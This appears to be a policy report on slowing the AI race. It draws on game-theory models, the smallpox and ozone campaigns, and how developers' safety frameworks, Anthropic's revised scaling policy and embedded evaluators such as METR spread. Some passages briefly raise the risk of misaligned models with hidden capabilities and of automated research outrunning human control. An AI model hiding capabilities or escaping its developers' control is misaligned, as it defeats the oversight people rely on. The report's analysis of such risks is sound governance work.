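Most of these models have two players, but the real race has more. If one defector is enough to spoil a slowdown and the payoffs in Carlsmith's example stay the same, a country with five independent rivals must think each is at least 86% likely to go slow, compared with 46% for a single rival. With ten rivals, the threshold rises to 93%. Fast detection could help a great deal. When everyone sees immediately that a firm has stopped, the main result of *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms. Each firm can stop knowing that the others will see it, and once all the others have stopped, the last firm prefers to stop too. This requires all the firms to be rational and to know that the others are, which is a demanding assumption for ten competitors.

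Finally, the people who make a country's decisions may gain or lose different things than the country does. Suppose a leader would get no credit for a joint slowdown and values a shared order at 0.5, no more than a rival's. The slowdown is then worth 0.45 to that leader and rushing alone is worth 0.5, so the leader faces a prisoner's dilemma while the country faces a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues point out that the party in power in the United States has to think about a presidential election every four years, which favours short-term results. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* raised a more personal motive, which is that getting superintelligence soon could let someone in power live far longer instead of dying of old age. The post's author doubted that many government officials think this way, but thought the heads of AI companies might.

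The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* care too little about a disaster because they count only their own lost profits as its cost. A government that also counts its citizens' lives can have good reason to slow down at a level of risk where its companies would still rather race.

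## Campaigns that ended a worldwide threat

At least twice, governments have worked together to end, or nearly end, a worldwide threat. They eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, and since 1987 they have stopped nearly all production of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Both campaigns were processes in Critch's sense, because many states and institutions each did a part and nobody imposed the result. Whether something similar could work for AI depends on why these two campaigns succeeded when efforts against other threats did not.

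### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the 20th century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*, although doctors had known how to prevent it since 1796. The Soviet Union had eliminated it by 1936, as had many developed countries, but it remained common elsewhere. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, asked the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), to eradicate the disease everywhere. The Assembly agreed by acclamation a year later, but little money followed. WHO's headquarters spent about $65,000 on smallpox research between 1960 and 1965, according to *Re-assessing the Foundations*, a history of the programme's origins.

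Governments had reasons to hesitate. In *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (2013), Klepac and D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who led the smallpox campaign, recall that four earlier attempts to eradicate a disease had failed, and that the one against malaria cost more than $2.5 billion. Even WHO's director-general doubted that eradication was possible. In 1966, after three days of debate, the Assembly approved a ten-year plan with a budget of $2.4 million a year. The plan needed 58 votes and got 60.

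The United States joined almost by accident. Its aid agency had planned to spend $7 million to vaccinate West African children against measles. Henderson objected because the vaccine cost $1.75 a dose and the countries could not keep paying once the aid stopped. Smallpox vaccine cost one or two cents a dose. His group proposed a combined programme for 18 countries at $35 million over five years, and to its surprise President Lyndon Johnson accepted the whole plan. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. Neither rival had to give up a weapon or trust the other to keep a promise, so cooperation was much easier than in a stag hunt.

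The campaign began in 1967 and aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in each country. As the medical article *Smallpox* explains, this worked in northern countries but not in the worst-affected ones, where health services were poor and refrigerators scarce. Vaccinating 80% of people might not be enough. Suppose each patient would infect five others if nobody were immune. If 80% of people have had a vaccine that always works, each patient infects one other on average, and the disease only just persists. If a quarter of the vaccinations fail, only 60% of people are immune, each patient infects two others on average, and the epidemic grows.

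The second part of the plan was to find and contain outbreaks. Every health centre reported its cases each week, and a team of two or three people then went to the area, vaccinated everyone nearby and searched for more cases. In the example, if teams arrive early enough to prevent 60% of the remaining infections, each patient infects 0.8 others on average and the outbreak dies out.

In India, reports of smallpox passed through so many offices that they usually arrived too late, so the campaign searched for cases itself. Some 130,000 health workers periodically searched every village, and eventually every house, in ten-day sweeps. The first sweeps found tens or hundreds of cases in places that had reported none, and India's last case came just over 18 months later. In Indonesia, one worker could map the outbreaks over a wide area by showing schoolchildren a picture of the rash, because children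 between 8 and 12 knew which houses had the disease.

Henderson thought the vaccine mattered even more than these ring teams, which are the best-known part of the campaign. In 1967 perhaps 80% of the vaccines meant for the programme were seriously substandard. Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands began testing the vaccines independently, and by 1973 all of those in use met the standard. The freeze-dried version survived for more than a month at 37°C, and vaccinators could learn to use a new forked needle in 15 minutes. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they had set up a system for finding and containing outbreaks.

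The number of countries with endemic smallpox fell from 31 in 1967 to five in 1973. The last natural case occurred in Merka, Somalia, in October 1977, and the Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. By the usual estimate, the campaign cost about $300 million, roughly an eighth of what governments had spent on the failed campaign against malaria. The affected countries paid most of it. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes Henderson as saying that, with few exceptions, these countries spent little more than they had already been spending to control the disease.

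Countries could then stop vaccinating, which is why the campaign counts as ending the threat rather than managing it. The virus infects only humans, so once the last chain of infection broke, it could return only from a laboratory. Even this ending, the clearest on record, is less secure now than in 1980, because the technology for recreating a virus has become easier to use. In 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta described building horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by mail.

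### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift up into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Sunlight splits the CFC and frees a chlorine atom, which then reacts in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

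The chlorine comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, far more than anyone had forecast. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, which was 13 years after the first warning, according to GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*. They acted while scientists were still unsure how ultraviolet radiation affects people, or even whether some of the suspected chemicals caused the ozone loss, according to *World Ozone Day*, an article from the German development research institute IDOS.

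The treaty at first required only a freeze on the main CFCs and then a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s. But its members could tighten this schedule by a two-thirds vote that bound all of them without another round of ratification. (Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each country has to ratify.) Expert panels reported regularly on the state of the science and on what industry could manage, and within five years the members had turned the cuts into a complete phase-out. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, consider this flexibility a keystone of the treaty's success. By 2009 governments had phased out 98% of the chemicals they had agreed to control.

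Members also stopped trading these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so joining became more attractive as membership grew. Suppose a country saves 10 units of cost by staying out, but loses 0.2 units for every percent of the world market inside the treaty. Joining becomes the better choice once the treaty covers more than half the market. No country had to go first, because the Protocol took effect only when at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

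Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund that pays to convert their industries. China and India joined the treaty only after rich countries had agreed to set up the fund. It is still running, and the Ozone Secretariat (2026), the treaty's administrative office, reported estimates that the fund will need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029.

Industry resisted at first, but it had less to lose than it might seem. *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* stresses that only a limited number of companies used these chemicals, so fewer actors had a veto, and that safer replacements were available. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only a few percent of its revenue from CFCs and could expect to sell the replacements.

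Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives estimates from the 2022 scientific assessment. If policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The size of the hole in a single year is a poor measure of recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades, while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) attributed the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong polar winds. According to a scientist it quotes, the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if CFC levels had been as high as in 2000.

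The treaty's hardest test so far involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. Countries report their own production, and all of them were supposed to have stopped making the gas by 2010. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka announced that emissions from 2014 to 2016 had been about 25% above the average for 2002 to 2012. Journalists and campaigners soon exposed Chinese foam makers who were using CFC-11. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* recounts that a later study traced at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. According to the science news service idw, Chinese inspectors found far less CFC-11 than the air measurements implied, but the authorities reported arrests, seizures and demolished plants. Global emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019.

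Researchers could measure the air without China's permission, and the damage was slow enough for the ozone layer to withstand several years of cheating. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) concluded in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that the response had probably avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. In the simulations in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, even ten years of such production delayed the end of the ozone hole by only a few years.

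The Protocol still exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exemption has become harmful. Together with space debris, these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The Protocol's members nevertheless put off a decision on the leaks in November 2025. The network that measures ozone is also shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Most of the incentive to make CFCs has gone, but safety still depends on monitoring the air. The ozone campaign therefore falls somewhere between managing a threat and ending it.

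### Threats that governments contained or left unfinished

Countries have done much to manage the threat from nuclear weapons but have not ended it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires every other member to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, North Korea left it and tested a bomb, and the original five have kept their arsenals. New START, the agreement that limited American and Russian long-range warheads, expired in February 2026. States that rely on nuclear weapons to deter their enemies have no obvious substitute for them, so the threat will persist as long as those states remain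 rivals.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, went further on paper. It bans every member from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, with no exception for a privileged group, but it has no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's documents, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history while a member. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. The Soviet Union had proposed eradicating smallpox, but according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme who moved to the United States, the programme also produced the virus by the ton for use as a weapon.

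This violation lasted far longer than the CFC-11 violation. From outside, a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, and it emits nothing that foreign scientists can routinely measure. Many Soviet officials also believed that the United States was cheating. In stag hunt terms, the Convention gave neither side a way to be confident that the other was keeping its promise.

Polio eradication has also missed its deadlines, even though nobody gains a strategic advantage from the disease. In 1988 the World Health Assembly decided to eradicate polio by 2000, according to Henderson without a plan or budget, and the virus is still circulating in 2026. Smallpox was much easier to fight. Every smallpox patient had a visible rash, and one dose of a vaccine that needed no refrigeration gave long-lasting protection. Most people with polio have no symptoms, and the virus once circulated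 undetected in Sudan for up to five years. The oral vaccine requires several doses and must be kept cold. It also contains live virus that can regain its ability to paralyse, and one such strain caused 278 confirmed cases in Nigeria between 2005 and 2009. A campaign with poor tools and hard-to-detect cases can therefore stall even when almost everyone wants it to succeed.

Henderson counted one success among the seven global eradication programmes launched by 2013, and he thought any of several obstacles could have stopped that one. Estimating the odds for AI from smallpox and ozone alone would be a mistake.

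### Conditions for an ending

Five conditions help explain the difference: the dangerous thing has a cheap substitute, few producers make it, others can detect violations, defecting brings no large gain, and starting again is difficult. The scores below are rough judgements.

| Threat | Cheap substitute | Few producers | Detectable violations | No large gain from defecting | Hard to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
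| Smallpox | Not needed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less so now |
| Ozone loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Biological weapons | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Polio | Not needed | No | Poorly | Yes | Partly |
| Advanced AI | Partly | At the frontier, for now | Partly | No, for those who doubt the danger | No |

A campaign can succeed without meeting every condition. Smallpox was endemic in 31 countries when the campaign began, but this mattered less because no government wanted to keep the disease. Few countries produce nuclear weapons, but that has not led them to give the weapons up. The gain from defecting seems to matter most, since a country that wants to keep something dangerous will also look for ways to hide it.

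AI most resembles the threats that past campaigns ended, CFCs in particular, in having few producers. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and they need large quantities of expensive chips. But these companies are in competing countries, and other companies are not far behind.

Substitutes are harder to find for AI than for CFCs. Refrigerators need a fluid that absorbs heat, but it does not have to release chlorine, so chemists could remove the harm and keep the benefit. Customers pay for AI that can plan, write software and do research across many fields, and those same abilities could make a system dangerous. Specialised systems can replace general ones for some purposes, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but they are poorly suited to a company that wants a machine able to do any job.

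AI training falls between the ozone and biological cases in how easy it is to detect. The largest training runs need buildings, electricity and chips that outsiders can notice, but computation leaves no trace in the atmosphere. Whether inspectors could reveal violations the way air samples revealed CFC-11 emissions depends on the agreement's design and on the hardware.

As in the stag hunt, how much a government would expect to gain by breaking an AI agreement depends on how dangerous it thinks rushing is. A government that thinks a rushed superintelligence would be safe could hope for wealth and military dominance far beyond what the Chinese foam makers could have gained. Health ministers already knew that smallpox was bad for their own countries, but governments would have to be persuaded that rushing is bad for theirs before an AI agreement could rely on similar incentives.

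AI does worst on the difficulty of restarting. The knowledge is public, and anyone can copy a trained model whose files have leaked or been published. Restarting also gets easier over time. If the compute needed for a given level of performance continues to halve every eight months, it will fall by a factor of about 33,000 in ten years. At the ends of the estimate's confidence interval, with halving times of 14 and 5 months, the factor would be nearly 400 or about 17 million. The recipe for CFC-11 is public too, but the amount needed to damage the ozone layer has stayed the same. An illegal factory has to make thousands of tonnes a year to matter, which is too much to produce in a garage.

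Both campaigns could also make mistakes, learn from them and still succeed. Health workers missed many smallpox outbreaks and contained them later, and the world had years to deal with the illegal CFC-11. But if a single AI project could cause an irreversible catastrophe, an agreement that catches most violations within five years might not be good enough. Defences that limit the damage from a rogue system would therefore add a layer of safety and also make AI more like the problems that governments have solved.

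### Arguments over the precedents

Some people who work on AI safety take the Montreal Protocol as a model. They argue that because there are only a few leading AI companies, governments could fairly easily pause them for a while if they wanted to. Under one proposal, governments would write thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities into law, on the grounds that the Protocol worked because scientists gave politicians measurable indicators to act on. The proposal would also penalize withdrawal, for example by denying market access to countries that leave, whereas countries can leave the Paris climate agreement without penalty.

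The first lesson needs some correction, because the Protocol limits how many tonnes of a chemical countries produce and consume, not how thin the ozone layer may become. Tonnes are easy to count, and chemists know roughly how much harm each one does. The closest equivalent for AI is compute, not capability, but the danger from a given amount of compute changes as methods improve. Adjusting the limits by vote, as the Protocol's members do, would help only if the votes came often enough to keep up with those improvements.

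The lesson about withdrawal applies better to AI, since AI developers depend on foreign chips, customers and investors. But the Protocol's trade measures only had to outweigh the modest savings from continuing to use CFCs. A government that expected AI to give it lasting dominance might accept the loss of trade, at least for the year or two it thought it needed.

Climate researchers and campaigners have already considered how far the Protocol's lessons apply to other problems. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) recommends its mix of incentives and penalties even for cyber threats. IDOS is more cautious: it draws on the Protocol to support a treaty against fossil fuels, but admits that the task is harder and that such a treaty can't reproduce everything that helped the Protocol succeed. *the success and failure of the montreal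 protocol*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also warns that the Protocol's lessons don't apply straightforwardly to the climate. This caution applies only partly to AI, which is closer to fossil fuels in its economic value but closer to CFCs in its number of producers.

Control of nuclear weapons is the other common model. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that efforts to build superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The nuclear record suggests that such an agency could slow the spread of a dangerous technology for decades, but it gives much less reason to expect the states already in the lead to stop.

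Both successful campaigns needed technology as well as restraint. Eradicating smallpox required a vaccine, and phasing out CFCs required other ways to keep food cold. The vaccine was more than 160 years old when Zhdanov made his proposal, but the CFC replacements were not ready when governments signed the Protocol. DuPont had dropped its search for them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation seemed likely again. A modest limit can therefore give companies a reason to develop the technology that makes a stricter one possible, if they expect the limit to tighten. For AI, that technology would have to include methods for building powerful systems safely, and nobody yet knows whether a deadline would produce them.

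## How safety practices spread among AI developers

AI companies adopted many of their safety practices before any law required them, whereas regulation pushed DuPont to look for CFC replacements. The AI companies adopted these practices partly by copying each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls this a race to the top.

The race starts when one developer adopts a practice that its rivals lack. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Once most leading companies follow the practice, it is an industry norm. A legislature can then make it compulsory without much resistance,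 because companies have shown they can operate under it. Amodei gives no figures, and he is describing his own company's strategy.

Whether rivals copy a safety practice should depend on how much a company loses by adopting it alone. Suppose a good reputation with recruits, customers and officials is worth 5 units to a company. A testing programme costs 2, whatever rivals do, so any company gains 3 by starting one. A company that holds back a new model for three months loses 20 if rivals keep releasing theirs, because customers leave, but only 4 if everyone waits. Counting the benefit to reputation, each company would gain 1 if they all waited, but a company that waited alone would lose 15. If this is roughly how AI companies decide, testing and reporting will spread from one company to the next, but restraint that drives customers to rivals will not.

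### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI published its own version three months later and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's policy plausibly encouraged both, as Anthropic (2026) claims, but the two companies may also have been responding to the British government, which had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023.

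In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, counts twelve of these 20 companies as having done so. All twelve describe how they will test for severe risks and respond with information security, safeguards on deployed models and internal accountability. Of the other eight, IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI on personal devices. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the remaining six as having published nothing: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France, Inflection in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. California, New York and the European Union have since made publishing a framework a legal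 requirement for some developers.

In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, 17 points above the best framework. Copying could not have raised scores further, because no company had better practices to copy. Almost none of the frameworks specified the level of capability at which the company would pause development.

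Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in what companies do, as opposed to what they write. They looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept the voluntary promises they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may protect its weights without publishing how, so these scores probably understate security. But strong security is expensive and slows researchers down, so it is likely to spread slowly.

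In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave no AI company a grade above C+ for safety, and it gave xAI a D. A year later, xAI had a failing grade. If a race to the top were improving safety practices at every company, the lowest grades should have risen.

Companies also sometimes break their own rules. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and xAI missed its deadline for a final safety framework by about three months. None of these lapses is known to have caused serious harm, but they show that companies face few consequences for missing voluntary deadlines.

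### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's framework, the one most companies had imitated, contained the most demanding promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

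Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also had practical reasons. It had expected its capability thresholds to supply clear evidence of danger that would persuade governments and rivals to act. Its models then passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. The plans also included safeguards that no company could achieve alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which RAND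 considers "currently not possible".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund add that a company had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because it would then face very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. One of its thresholds is AI that doubles the speed of AI progress. At that point, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, examine its models for bad tendencies and publish the findings for outside review. For the industry, the policy recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody could use its models to cause a catastrophe, including the developer's own chief executive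 and users backed by a powerful state. Anthropic's own plan is mostly a list of tasks, and the company could complete them all without being able to make that argument.

An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay:

- **A clear lead:** if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
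- **Careful competitors:** if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their level of safety and delay as long as that takes.
- **A better practice elsewhere:** if a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

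Anthropic has not committed to delay in a close race with a careless rival, the case that worries people most. One careless rival is enough to remove its duty to match the others. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about every competitor, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

It is not obvious how much Anthropic gave up. According to Williams and Freund, the first version already had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency", and the second widened it to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely. The change was to the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. In a stag hunt,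 this is like waiting to see whether anyone else goes after the stag before setting out. If every company waits for the others, none will adopt the stricter safeguards.

Critics were angrier that Anthropic broke its promise than about the practical effect of breaking it. Some had heard Anthropic employees describe the policy as binding, and argued that a company that can rewrite its commitment at any time has not committed itself to anything. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people think its commitment to pause was firmer than it was. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering anything in return, and that a report admitting to high risk will alarm people less than a pause would have. They argue that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation.

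They nevertheless viewed the change fairly positively, because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They particularly like two new duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that also covers internal models posing significant extra risks. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. So far it has done both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its case on misaligned models on eight separate claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October the company met a goal on automated testing of its safeguards almost three months early, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it.

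Four amendments followed in less than five months, according to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Some strengthened oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, can now order an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also made explicit that it may pause even when the appendix doesn't require it. Other amendments loosened the policy. The unredacted risk reports now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. The research threshold no longer counts as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much.

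In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold after all. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) quotes a filing to investors in which the company based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Under the new policy, crossing the threshold triggers the tasks in Anthropic's plan and more outside review, but not an automatic halt.

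### Evaluators inside the companies

Rivals, governments and the public cannot rely on a safety report if only the company has seen the evidence. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. At the end of that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms more critically as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

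Six METR employees began work at Anthropic in October, with company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The practice reached OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, about two months after Amodei's promise, compared with three months for safety frameworks in 2023. The White House accord probably helped, so the spread was again not due only to companies copying each other.

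The power to redact has already limited what an outside reviewer could publish. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, since publishing such methods could speed up the race, but the redactions leave readers with conclusions they can't check. METR was at least free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

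This may be enough for a joint slowdown, because a rival only needs to know whether Anthropic is keeping to a limit. METR now has staff or agreements at both companies, so in principle it could, without revealing secrets, confirm to each that the other is keeping a promise. Both companies would have to ask METR to do this and trust its answer.

The blogger SE Gyges doubts that METR deserves so much trust. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), written a month before the team moved in, Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to give up an audit. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its risk reports exclude anyone with a financial interest in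 the company or a relative, partner or housemate there, but not people with friends there.

More seriously, Gyges points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a bad report, because the supervisor's power comes from the law. METR can publish a warning, and Anthropic's reputation would suffer if it then expelled METR, but METR can't order Anthropic to stop a training run. Embedded evaluators therefore improve risk evaluation a good deal but don't provide capability restraint.

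### What spreads and what doesn't

Most of the record fits the prediction about cost.

| Practice | Does it cost much more if rivals don't follow? | How far it has spread |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | No | 12 of the 20 companies that promised one |
| Filters that block help with biological weapons | Slightly | Anthropic and some others |
| Evaluators inside the company | Slightly | Anthropic and OpenAI |
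| Protecting weights from the most capable states | Yes | Anthropic recommends it but won't promise it alone |
| An unconditional promise to pause if safeguards aren't ready | Yes | Anthropic withdrew the nearest thing to one |
| Holding back new models | Yes | Anthropic, since November 2026 |

The filters show that a framework can lead a company to take concrete safety measures. Anthropic says it developed the filters to meet its own standard, and some other companies have since built similar ones. The filters cost money and annoy some customers, but a company can run them and still compete.

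Pressure from governments has mostly favoured the easier practices too. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order for voluntary government review of frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that he had cancelled an earlier signing because he didn't like the text and didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. A government with these priorities will accept tests that companies can finish quickly but resist any that delay a release.

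Developers that publish their models' weights can copy only some of what Anthropic does. They can test a model before release. Before OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. But once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't filter their requests, watch for misuse or take the model back. If an open-weight model fails its tests, the only reliable safeguard is not to publish it. These developers therefore have to make sacrifices for safety sooner than companies that keep their models on their own servers.

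This matters most in China, where developers now make the best open-weight models. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a detailed risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025. So the easier practices have reached China in some form. But Amodei's mechanism depends on companies competing for the same recruits and customers, and an engineer in Beijing who turns down Zhipu is unlikely to join Anthropic instead. Pressure on Chinese developers would have to come mainly from their own government, or from foreign customers who care how a model was tested.

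The best evidence against the prediction is that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It did this alone, nine months after dropping its promise to pause and less than three weeks after updating its prospectus for investors. So either a company loses less by going first than the example above assumes, or Anthropic's leaders care about more than that loss.

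Still, the pause applies only to general release, and Amodei continues to call a pause in development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic loses revenue by holding back a product, but it can keep building stronger models and may lose little of its technical lead. Rivals have had only five days to respond, so it is too early to tell whether they will copy the pause or try to win over the waiting customers.

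## Joint slowdowns by competing AI companies

In a joint slowdown, competing AI companies agree to hold back together so that none loses customers to the others. When Anthropic held back its new models in November 2026, no rival had promised to do the same. Two months earlier, the heads of Anthropic and three other leading American developers had all called for a slower pace. That is a good start if the situation is a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do too, but the companies would still have to agree on when and how to slow down.

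### What an agreement has to settle

The companies need a shared measure of pace. Training compute is easy to count, but better methods let a company achieve more with the same amount. Test scores measure capabilities more directly, but they provide little information once models solve nearly every task. The companies could also measure the time between model generations.

Companies that agree to slow down together have to choose what to limit. Everyone can see a release, so a limit on releases is easy to check, but a company could still use its unreleased models to build stronger ones. A limit on training would prevent some of that. A limit on automated AI research would apply to the work most likely to accelerate progress, but this work happens inside the company and is hard to distinguish from ordinary programming.

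An agreement also needs a trigger, so that all the companies start together, and a condition for restarting, so that no single company can prolong the slowdown indefinitely or declare it over. Each company has to be able to check that the others are complying. The companies also need legal protection, because competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly much like an agreement to raise prices.

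### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a group of 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories, who later numbered 1,171, included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated research could speed up AI progress until nobody could understand or control the results, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

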